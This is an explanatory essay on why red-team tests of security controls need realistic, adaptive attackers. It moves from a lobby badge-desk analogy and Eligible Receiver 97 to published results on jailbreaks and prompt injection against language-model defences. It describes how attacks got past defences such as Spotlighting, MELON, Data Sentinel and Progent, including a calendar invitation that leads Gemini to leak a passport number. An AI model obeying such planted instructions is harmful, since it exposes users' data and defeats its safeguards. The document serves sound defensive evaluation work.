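# Why red team tests of controls should use realistic attack conditions rather than design-time assumptions

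## What are controls, red teams and design-time assumptions?

Red teaming means testing a defence by having people attack it with permission. Armies, intelligence agencies, airport authorities and companies with computer networks all do it, and developers of AI models have more recently started to. The defence being tested is called a control, a general word for any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harmful act. Locks, spam filters and guard posts are controls, as is an alarm together with the people who answer it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security control* more narrowly, as a measure that protects the information of a system or an organisation. A companion NIST entry includes personnel and buildings, so it also covers a guard at a desk. A control meant to stop people misusing an AI model is usually called a safeguard.

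NIST's *red team* entry defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack. Its aim is to improve the defence by demonstrating both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, so a team that reports only its break-ins has met only part of that aim. The defenders are called the blue team. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, they defend over a significant period, in a setting that resembles normal operations, while a neutral white team referees. The same entry also uses "blue team" for outside reviewers who examine a customer's network with the customer's cooperation, often before a red team arrives, but here the term means the defenders. Some writers use "red team" more broadly too. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, includes devil's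 advocates. A devil's advocate attacks a plan or an argument, which is useful but does not test a control.

The colours come from war games, in which red played the enemy and blue played one's own side (StrategyPage, *Murphy's Law*, 2015). During the Cold War red meant the Soviet Union, and by the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was running such simulations for the US military. In the 1970s the US government and its contractors sent "tiger teams" to break into shared computers, and the teams nearly always got in. Histories of the subject often single out a later exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, which ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies (Martelle, *Eligible Receiver 97*, 2018). The NSA's director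 told the Senate that it was a no-notice exercise, meaning that participants had no advance warning (Minihan, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, 1998). The team only simulated its attacks on power and telephone systems, but it really did break into many military computers. It used commonly available hacker tools throughout, according to declassified briefing slides (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*). Role players also hijacked a ship at sea. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command, which Martelle traces directly to the exercise.

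To know whom to imitate, a red team needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Minihan divided threat into intentions and capabilities, and he counted trained people and money as capabilities along with technology and information. He also separated the "unstructured" threat posed by people with little money and short-term goals from the "structured" threat posed by patient, well-funded adversaries with intelligence support. He took the 1997 exercise to show that fewer than thirty moderately sophisticated people with a nominal budget could do considerable damage to inadequately protected systems.

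A threat model can describe attackers as they probably are, with the knowledge, skill and freedom of action that real ones have, or it can describe a worst-case attacker who knows the control fully and has ample time and resources. A test runs under realistic attack conditions if it uses the first kind of model and the defenders know only what they would know on an ordinary day. The two kinds of model lead to different tests and support different conclusions.

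### A desk that checks badges

At the visitor desk in an office lobby, a guard asks each visitor for a badge, compares the face with the photograph and the name with a list, and opens the gate if both match. The designers included these checks to catch impostors. They also assumed certain things about visitors, staff and the building, and the checks achieve little if those assumptions are wrong. Design-time assumptions are what the designers of a control believed about attackers, users or surroundings when they built it. This desk relies on at least five.

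A building's security may be designed on the assumption that visitors use the front door. If every tester who plays an impostor walks up to the front desk, the test measures only the guard. It misses the loading bay at the back, where smokers prop the door open with a brick.

One design-time assumption might be that badges are hard to copy. If testers print some cards with last year's logo and the guard catches them all, they have learned that the guard can spot bad forgeries, but not whether the guard would spot a good one made from a photograph on the company's website of an employee wearing a badge.

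One design-time assumption is that the guard is not hurried. Tests tend to happen at a convenient time, such as eleven on a Tuesday, when there is one visitor at the desk and the guard can take as long as necessary over each card. At five to nine, there may be forty people in the queue, some of them important and annoyed.

One design-time assumption is that staff do not hold doors for strangers. A red team test can't check this if its rules forbid testers to speak to employees or require them to approach the door alone, because no employee then has the chance to hold it for a stranger carrying a box.

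Another assumption is that the badge list is current. This one is worse than the others because the testers can make the same mistake. To find out who should get in, they ask the office that supplies the desk with its list, and they get the same list. It still includes a contractor whom the company dismissed last month. When someone turns up with his badge and the guard opens the gate, the testers mark the guard correct.

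The guard could score 100 per cent in all of these tests, honestly run, while every one of the five assumptions was false.

How an assumption arose affects how a tester might find it. Some assumptions are written down. For example, the contract for the badges may specify a hologram, and the site manual may require the personnel office to send the desk the names of leavers every evening. A tester can go through these documents line by line and try to make each statement false, which takes effort but not cleverness.

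People make other assumptions without noticing. Probably no document says that the guard will have enough time. *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998) reports a computing example from Ellie Padgett, of the NSA office that supplied the 1997 red team. She said that people generally assume what they read on a screen is correct, and do not ask whether someone has altered it. Defenders can also easily assume that they know their own system until someone asks for a map of it. One lesson Padgett drew from the exercise was that they needed such a map, showing the equipment and the connections between the parts.

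Unnoticed assumptions can also make two sound controls conflict. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the NIST catalogue that US federal agencies work from, notes that organisations add controls bit by bit, and that encrypting the traffic inside a network can stop monitoring tools from working. Whoever set up the monitoring assumed that the traffic would be readable. A common source of blind spots about attackers is what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, which the University at Albany (2019) defines as the biased assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's own values, perceptions, goals and way of deciding. For example, a designer who would never consider climbing in through a loading bay may not think to lock it.

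Finally, the system itself enforces some assumptions. If the gate is a full-height turnstile that lets one person through per badge, the assumption that "staff do not hold doors" no longer depends on how staff behave. A tester would then examine the turnstile, especially the conditions in which it stops working, such as when a fire alarm makes it swing free. NIST describes a computing equivalent, in which a system writes its activity log to media that nobody can overwrite. This enforces the assumption that the log has not changed since it was written, but the protection begins only when the record reaches the media. If an intruder falsifies an entry before that point, the false record is preserved permanently.

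The same assumption can fall into any of these categories, depending on the building. One firm has a rule in its staff handbook about holding doors open for others, another has a turnstile, and a third has never thought about the issue.

### Scans, audits, penetration tests and red team exercises

Organisations examine their controls in several ways, and an outsider who is told "we had it tested" can easily assume the most demanding one was used.

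In a vulnerability scan, software checks the machines on a network for a list of known weaknesses, such as a program that lacks a security update. The scan is cheap, quick and repeatable, but it finds only what is on the list. In the office building, it might find that the computer behind the badge reader is out of date, but it would not detect the brick in the back door.

An audit compares what is in place with what a rule or standard requires. NIST distinguishes compliance monitoring, which verifies that the required measures exist, from effectiveness monitoring, which checks whether they continue to work. An ordinary audit is mostly compliance monitoring. It can find an unstaffed shift or a missing signature in the visitors' book, but it will not normally find that a visitor who signed was not who they claimed to be. If the standard does not mention loading bays, the auditor has no reason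 to inspect them.

In a penetration test, skilled people try to get in by finding and exploiting weaknesses, within agreed limits of time, resources and skill. This shows whether an attacker could use a weakness and whether several small ones add up to a large one. Penetration tests can also be physical, and NIST provides for announced or unannounced attempts to get through a facility's entrances. A test of an office might show that a stranger can walk from the loading bay to the server room in four minutes.

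A red team exercise tests the organisation as well as its locks and software. The attackers pursue a goal that would harm the organisation, partly to test whether anyone notices, whom they tell, and what happens next. The attackers may deceive people by email, by telephone or in person, or read a password over someone's shoulder. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes "reflecting real-world conditions" in its definition, though establishing what those conditions are takes some work.

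Only this sort of exercise could have produced several of the 1997 findings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed national decision-making that was too slow for the speed of the attacks, no process for coordinating the department's defence, and little ability to detect an attack. A scanner could not have reported the first two. The same slides record that the trouble with warning, detection and coordination recurred in February 1998, during a real intrusion codenamed Solar Sunrise. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on the attackers, two sixteen-year-olds in California. The intrusion supports the 1997 list, which one might otherwise discount a little because it comes from the institutions that ran the exercise and much of the record was secret for years.

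These labels are used inconsistently, and the boundary between the last two is especially unclear. NIST treats red team exercises as an extension of penetration testing. The Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001) uses a different scheme, with vulnerability assessments, vulnerability evaluations and red teaming as its headings. The label on a report is therefore a weak guide to what the testers did. It helps more to know what they were free to try and whether the defenders knew they were coming.

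### What the attacker knows, where they start and whether they adapt

Testers use terms from software engineering to describe how much the attackers are told beforehand. In a white-box test, the attackers receive inside details, which at the badge desk would be the guard's written instructions, the badge design, the shift roster and a plan of the cameras. In a black-box test, they get little more than the organisation's name and have to learn the rest by watching. Anything in between is grey-box. For a machine-learning model, white-box access usually means that the attacker can read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. NIST's standard method for penetration tests starts with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system, which puts it at the white-box end. This saves the testers weeks of observation,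 but they learn less about what an outsider could have found out alone.

A related choice is where the attack begins. In an assumed breach test, the organisation gives the red team the access a successful intruder would have, such as an ordinary employee's account, or a valid visitor's badge and entry past the gate. The testers then see how far they can get. They can learn a lot about the controls further in, but nothing about the front desk, because they didn't have to get past it.

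Tests also differ in whether the attacks are tailored to the control. In a static test, the testers fix the attacks in advance and do not change them. For example, they present twenty forged badges one after another and count how many the guard accepts. An adaptive attack is designed or revised in response to the particular control it faces. After a few refusals, a tester may notice that the guard checks the photograph but never the expiry date, and return with a genuine badge of her own that has expired. The attack would also be adaptive if she had read the guard's instructions beforehand and brought the expired badge on her first visit. Knowledge of the control makes an attack adaptive only if the tester uses it to design or revise the attack. A white-box tester who has every document about the desk can still bring the same twenty forgeries he uses at every other building.

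Red team results are usually measured by the attack success rate, which commonly means either the share of attempts that defeat the control or the share of goals the attacker achieves. The two figures can differ widely. For example, if an attacker's only goal is to reach the server room and she gets in on her tenth visit after being turned away nine times, she has succeeded in 10 per cent of her attempts and achieved 100 per cent of her goals.

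## Why can a control pass its designers' test and fail against an attacker?

The guard at the badge desk can catch every forgery that the testers bring, and a thief can still walk in through the loading bay. The explanation has four premises:

1. A test result holds for the attacks and conditions that the testers tried.
2. Designers' tests tend to share the blind spots of the design.
3. An attacker chooses a method after the control exists, and looks for a case where one of its assumptions fails.
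4. A test that gives its attackers the same freedom can expose that failure first.

Most of the argument depends on the statement about designers, which needs evidence because it is a claim about how people behave. The statement about test results is little more than a definition.

### A result covers what the testers tried

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried two kinds of jailbreak on a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable. The first kind ended every harmful request with the same odd string of characters, which a computer search had produced earlier. The second used a search to wrap each request in ordinary, fluent sentences. At the same setting, the filter blocked all 100 prompts with the string and none of the 100 fluent ones. A designer who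 tested only with the string could accurately report that the filter blocked every jailbreak tested.

The filter was tested with two small models from 2023, but its scores were the same with both. Other safeguards were less sensitive to the choice of attack. A guard model, which is a second language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, stopped at least 96 per cent of both kinds. But while 3 per cent of the fluent attacks succeeded with the guard in place, the figure rose to 19 per cent when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts. This attacker used about a thirtieth of the search budget.

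A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the control. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or bank transfers. They planted instructions in material the agent would read while it worked, an attack called prompt injection. On one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded, whether the control was on or off. In the case they traced, the agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. If they had tested only with the control on, they might have wrongly credited it with stopping every attack.

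Ordinary product testing can also miss failures that an attacker could exploit. *Security in the Real World*, on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's website Schneier on Security, contrasts safety engineering, which deals with random faults, with security, where an adversary repeatedly makes the wrong thing fail at the wrong time. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. That failure rate may be acceptable if inputs are random, but an attacker who has found the failing input can send it every time.

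### Designers test for what they thought of

Designers usually choose test attacks based on the same assumptions about the attacker that they made when they built the control. They have usually built the control to stop the attacks they thought of, so it already handles most of the attacks they test.

Cryptographers have long complained about a similar problem. In 1864 Charles Babbage remarked that everyone even moderately familiar with codebreaking feels sure he can construct a cipher that nobody else can read. *Schneier's Law* quotes Babbage as a forerunner of Schneier's own rule: "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." Schneier objects to people offering their own failure to break a system as evidence that it is unbreakable.

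Machine-learning research has produced better evidence than anecdotes, much of it about adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. The designers of almost all thirteen had run their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got round every defence and cut its accuracy well below the published figure. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. Because the successful attacks needed only well-known tools, Tramèr and colleagues blamed the designers' testing methods.

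One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how a control's design can make its own test unreliable. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to the image will push the classifier furthest towards a mistake. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All deliberately built a network whose gradient is useless, because tiny changes to the image make its internal activity jump about. A test that relies on the gradient then finds no successful attacks, though there may be as many images that fool the classifier as before.

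Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a direct check for tests that miss flaws. They replaced only the last stage of a defended classifier and trained the new stage so that every original image was certain to have an image within the permitted distance that would fool the classifier. Then they ran the designers' own attack on it. An attack that cannot find a flaw known to exist gives no reason to believe that the unmodified classifier lacks one. The designers' tests failed this check for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and stronger attacks broke the remaining two.

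These results are strong but cover a narrow field. Tramèr and colleagues reported the outcome for all thirteen defences they picked, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the sample cannot give a failure rate for designers in general. Academic authors also have a reason to want their defence to look good, which an office's security manager may not share. Still, the same problem can arise whenever people test a control with the ideas they used to build it, even if they have no wish to look good and the control doesn't involve neural networks.

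### The attacker chooses last

Attackers aren't limited to the attacks the designers anticipated. Schneier on Security's *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* gives the example of art thieves who cut through the walls of houses with a chain saw. An alarm on the doors and windows, however expensive, doesn't stop them because its designers assumed burglars would enter that way. Thieves who arrive after the alarm is installed can see what it covers and choose another way in.

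Attackers can also learn by trying. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how an attacker on a language model keeps learning about the defence over repeated attempts, while a fixed defence does not adapt to the attacker. In its experiments, a guard that had kept the success rate of a fixed attack near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection. Its fixed attacks used templates written without regard to the defence, while in its adaptive attacks the planted text was revised in response to the results. Defences that did best against the templates let through up to 50 per cent of the adaptive attacks. The model in that comparison was small, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had already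 found the same pattern in twelve published defences.

Many attackers lack both the skill and the patience for this, but a method that one attacker finds can spread to the rest.

### The argument in symbols

Write $d$ for the control and $a$ for an attack, and let $S(a,d)$ be the chance that the attack defeats the control. An attack here includes its circumstances, so a forged badge at eleven on a Tuesday and the same badge at five to nine count as two attacks. Let $T$ be the set of attacks that the designers fixed in advance, and $A$ the set of all attacks open to the attacker. The designers' test estimates the largest value of $S$ in $T$, and the attacker looks for the largest value in $A$. If $A$ contains everything in $T$, then

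$$\max_{a \in T} S(a,d) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} S(a,d).$$

The left side cannot be larger, because the attacker could use any attack that the designers used. The two sides are equal if the designers included the best possible attack. Otherwise, their figure understates the danger by an amount that can't be determined from the figure alone. Many test reports are weaker still, because they give the average over $T$ instead of the maximum.

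Carlini and colleagues define the robustness of an image classifier in much the same way, as the worst result that any permitted change to an image can produce, averaged over many images. A few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate ordinary average performance, but they can easily miss the worst case, so testers have to search for it. For this reason Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal. The designers have to show that no attack works, but they can report only that the attacks they tried failed.

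The inequality fails if the testers use something that no real attacker could get, such as a master key lent by the site manager. The test may then exaggerate the danger. The inequality also applies only to true rates, and a measured rate can be too high by chance, especially after few trials.

How widely to draw $A$ depends on whose question the test is meant to answer. Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone who claims to have broken a defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. By that standard, if a locksmith promises only that nobody can pick the lock, the thief with the chain saw has not proved the locksmith wrong. But the owner of the house has still lost the paintings, so the owner should draw $A$ more widely than the locksmith does.

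### Ten types of attack

Suppose ten types of attack are possible against a control. Its designers thought of eight and tested them, and each succeeds 1 per cent of the time. They did not think of the other two, which each succeed 60 per cent of the time. The designers report an attack success rate of 1 per cent, which is correct for the attacks they tested.

| What the attacker does | Calculation | Chance of success |
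|---|---|---|
| Tries one of the tested types once | given | 1% |
| Tries one type, picked at random | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% | 12.8% |
| Tries each of the ten types once | 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.4² | about 85% |
| Tries one of the weak types three times | 1 − 0.4³ | about 94% |

An attacker who knows nothing about the control and picks a type at random succeeds almost thirteen times as often as the report suggests. One who works through all ten types needs only persistence. If the designers' figure held for all ten, that attacker's chance of success would be under 10 per cent. The attacker in the last row needs some knowledge, but can get it by working through the types, since whichever one succeeds is probably weak.

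The calculations for repeated tries assume that the tries are independent, which is not always true. A success rate of 60 per cent might mean that every guard is fooled six times in ten, or that six guards in ten are always fooled and the other four never are. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by trying the same guard again. Failed attempts may also give the attacker away. If the first refusal brings the police, the chance for a weak type stays at 60 per cent, still sixty times the reported figure.

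In this example, the test leaves out both weak types because the designers did not think of them, which is also why the control is weak against them. If the designers had chosen eight of the ten types at random, they would have missed both weak types only about 2 per cent of the time, because only one of the 45 possible choices leaves out both.

### Two layers

A second control may add less protection than designers expect, because the attackers who get past the first may also get past the second. Suppose that a visitor who gets past the badge desk meets another guard at the lift, and that each guard lets through 1 per cent of impostors. If their failures are independent, 0.01 per cent of impostors get past both, but if the same impostors fool both guards, the figure is 1 per cent and the second guard adds nothing. This could happen if both guards work from the same out-of-date list, so that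 both accept the dismissed contractor's badge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the cases in between. It becomes simple when each layer lets through the same share $p$ of inputs. The share that gets past both is then

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. A little correlation does a lot of damage. With two layers at 1 per cent, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint figure from 0.01 to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times as much. Layers can also do better than independence if each catches exactly what the other misses, which is a good reason to choose ones that work differently. Whether they fail differently is something to measure.

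The formula covers two layers that check the same input side by side. A real attacker faces the assembled system and can search for something that gets through all of it, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked some assembled systems. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tried let through fewer attacks than its better member did alone. One pair let through 72.3 per cent, against 72.0 per cent for the better of the two. This is a harsh test of layering, because most of these safeguards were nearly useless against this attacker on their own. Combining six did help, letting through 57.3 per cent of attacks, against 64.7 per cent for the best of the six alone. But the prediction from testing the six separately and counting only the requests that got past all of them was 47.3 per cent.

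Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get out of the model than others, whichever safeguard was in place. They could not show that any two safeguards failed together because their mechanisms were alike. Either way, the system's owner cannot work out how often both safeguards will fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. Nasr and colleagues also got past several filters used in combination.

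### Giving the testers the same freedom

If the problem is that $T$ is smaller than $A$, the obvious remedy is to let testers choose their attacks after seeing the control. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, tested the same defences with attacks chosen before seeing them and attacks chosen afterwards. In their scenario, the attacker sends the user a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, and the user asks Gemini to summarise it. The attack succeeds if Gemini copies the user's passport number into the calendar entry, where the attacker can read it.

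Researchers tested three automated attack methods against eight defences. They first developed the hidden text against a model with no defence and tried the results on each defended version. They then developed it again with the defence in place, so that the attack could adapt to it. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adaptive attack did as well as or better than the one developed without the defence.

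In the other eight it did worse. This is consistent with the inequality, because an automated search is only one way of adapting, and a real attacker could have used whichever text worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search misleading feedback without being any harder to beat, much as the useless gradient did in k-Winners-Take-All. A red team likewise tries only some of the attacks open to an attacker, so it isn't guaranteed to find a flaw before an attacker does.

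An organisation can at least check whether its testers can find a flaw by planting one, as Zimmermann and colleagues did. In a building, the owner could leave one window unlatched and see whether the red team reports it.

### Objections

Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, because the person who proposes a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses. Some designers do this well. Progent is a control on what AI agents may do. Its designers used their knowledge of how it works to attack it, and reported success rates between about 0.5 and 4.2 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues attacked it independently, on a different model and with their own attack, and their success rate of 2.6 per cent fell within that range.

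Designers may not want to see their control fail. Carlini and colleagues observe that people who have worked hard to make a defence strong can easily assume that it is, and they tell designers to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to show that the defence doesn't work. Some people can do this after a year of building a defence, but an organisation should not count on it. It can instead give the designers' knowledge to people who have no stake in the result. Tramèr and colleagues did much the same when they read the designers' papers and source code and then beat the thirteen defences they tested.

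Another objection, which is largely right, is that some assumptions need no adversarial test because the system enforces them. For example, a stranger carrying a box can't persuade an employee to hold a turnstile open. Most controls lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but enforcement removes the attack from $A$ entirely, including versions that nobody thought to test.

Progent is a program outside the language model that checks each action the agent tries to take against a set of rules, so an attacker who persuades the model must still get the action past this check. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, a standard attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. They then targeted Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes the rules, by disguising the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved. This attack succeeded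 2.6 per cent of the time, slightly less than the standard attack, possibly because the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack design on one weak model and has not been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds its own products on the same principle. They acknowledge that such enforcement does not stop an attacker who can do the damage entirely through permitted actions, or one who aims to make the agent give its user a misleading summary. It also relies on correct rules, and in this test it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent. When an assumption is enforced, testers therefore have less to check in the enforcement mechanism itself and more around it, such as who grants permissions.

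The last objection is that fixed tests are practical. They take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and they catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. If the badge desk faces the same twenty forgeries every month and suddenly accepts six of them, something has changed at the desk. An adaptive test makes such a change harder to identify because the attackers also change between rounds. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. That is fair when someone claims a defence is secure, but too harsh when the aim is only to check that this month's version is no worse than last month's.

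It makes sense to keep fixed attacks in the test and add adaptive ones, because adding attacks can raise the highest success rate found but never lower it. In those eight combinations at Google DeepMind, a team that ran only the adaptive attacks would have reported the defence as stronger than it was.

The extra cost can be small when software carries out the attacks. Shi and colleagues put the cost of producing a highly successful hidden text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than ten dollars. Skilled people cost far more, but the attacks they find can be added to the fixed set and rerun for very little.

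## What happened when machine-learning defences met attackers who adapted?

Researchers have proposed defences for machine-learning models for more than a decade, and other researchers have kept breaking them. Many of these defences have two published attack success rates, one for attacks fixed in advance and one for attacks adapted to the defence. The gap between them gives a rough idea of how much a fixed test can miss.

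### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Some early defences tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. Their designers assumed that an altered image differs from a natural one in some way that the attacker can't avoid. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and broke them all, whether or not the attacker could see inside the model. For each detector, they changed the attack to search for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They concluded that the supposed differences were not inherent in adversarial examples.

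In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and got round seven. All seven had gradients that were useless to an attacker, as did the later defence k-Winners-Take-All. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and found that no single strategy would have worked against all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each attack has to be tuned to the defence it targets.

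One method, adversarial training, did hold up. Designers train the classifier on adversarial examples and keep searching for new ones that fool it as it learns, so adaptive attack is part of the training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the method as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of attack outside the threat model used in training.

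### Twelve defences for language models

According to Nasr and colleagues, testing got worse when researchers moved to language models. Designers often reused lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on older models, or ran a general-purpose automated attack without adapting it to the defence. Automated attacks are also harder to run on text than on images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or about a quarter of a million queries, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

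*Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), mentions an earlier study in which adaptive attacks on language models had a 50 per cent success rate against eight prompt-injection defences. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on twelve defences. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

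The researchers considered attackers with white-box access, attackers with black-box access, and attackers in between, who can only send inputs but see the model's output probabilities as well as its output. They assumed plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

Their attacks came in four families, all of which repeat the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them, keeping the best and revising.

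- Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text should help most.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well.
- In a search attack, one language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers do all of this by hand.

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. After each attempt, participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions.

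For each defence, Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, and these procedures differ. The researchers warn that attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, so a defence with a rate of 71 per cent is not necessarily better than one with a rate of 96 per cent.

### Which assumptions failed

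Three of the twelve defences only change the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The designers of both assumed that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants. But an attacker can present the harmful action as something the user's task requires, and a model that concentrates on the task may then carry it out. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The third defence, RPO, adds a protective instruction optimised against known jailbreaks, and an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98 per cent of the time.

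Three other defences rely on the assumption that a model trained on enough examples of attacks will resist new ones. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a static benchmark, but the search attack reached 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ both failed in every case tested.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both it and the original model. The extra training cut the success rate of a standard fixed attack from 35 to 5 per cent, but it cut the search attack's success rate only from 100 to 96 per cent. It also raised the median number of queries before the search attack's first success from 14 to 37, which might matter if someone is watching for repeated attempts.

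Four of the defences are filters, separate models that check text for signs of an attack. Their designers trained them on known attacks and harmless text, and assumed new attacks would look like the known ones. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, which a filter can't block without also blocking many real ones. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against three of the filters and 71 per cent against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker often couldn't. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

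The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and adds the suspect text, on the assumption that any text able to hijack the model will also stop it repeating the word. An attack using reinforcement learning found text that hijacked the model while still letting it repeat the word, and got past the defence in every case.

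MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as caused by planted text. This works only if planted text has the same effect in both runs. Even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find text that worked only in the real run. When the attacker knew how MELON works, the rate rose to 95 per cent.

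Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new tricks among the search attack's successes. The attacker mostly needed to keep trying known ideas against the defence.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks

Seven of the twelve defences can be added to any model, and Nasr and colleagues tested these on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. It simulates an agent working in an office, on a messaging service, in a bank and at a travel agency, and includes a set of fixed injections. They used every setting except the bank. These results are the closest they have to a like-for-like comparison, though they excluded some impossible tasks when testing Protect AI. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed and the success rates of one fixed attack and the search attack.

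| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
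| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The table omits the fixed attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini because its success rate was 0 per cent in every row, including the row with no defence. A perfect score against that attack on that model is therefore no evidence that a defence works.

On Gemini, the search attack had its lowest success rate, 71 per cent, against PIGuard, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place as before. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search attack's success by about a third. That may be a real benefit, but the search ran only once on each task, and results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues think the attack would also reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget.

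### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 scenarios where both had been used. Each scenario combined a task, a model and, in most cases, a defence. The search attack succeeded in 69 per cent of the scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

This comparison favours the humans, because as many as several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one attempt with no restarts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. It seems fair to conclude that a crowd of people beat one run of a program, and that the program did about as well as a keen individual. The people also needed fewer queries than the search, and the best participant needed as few as 50.

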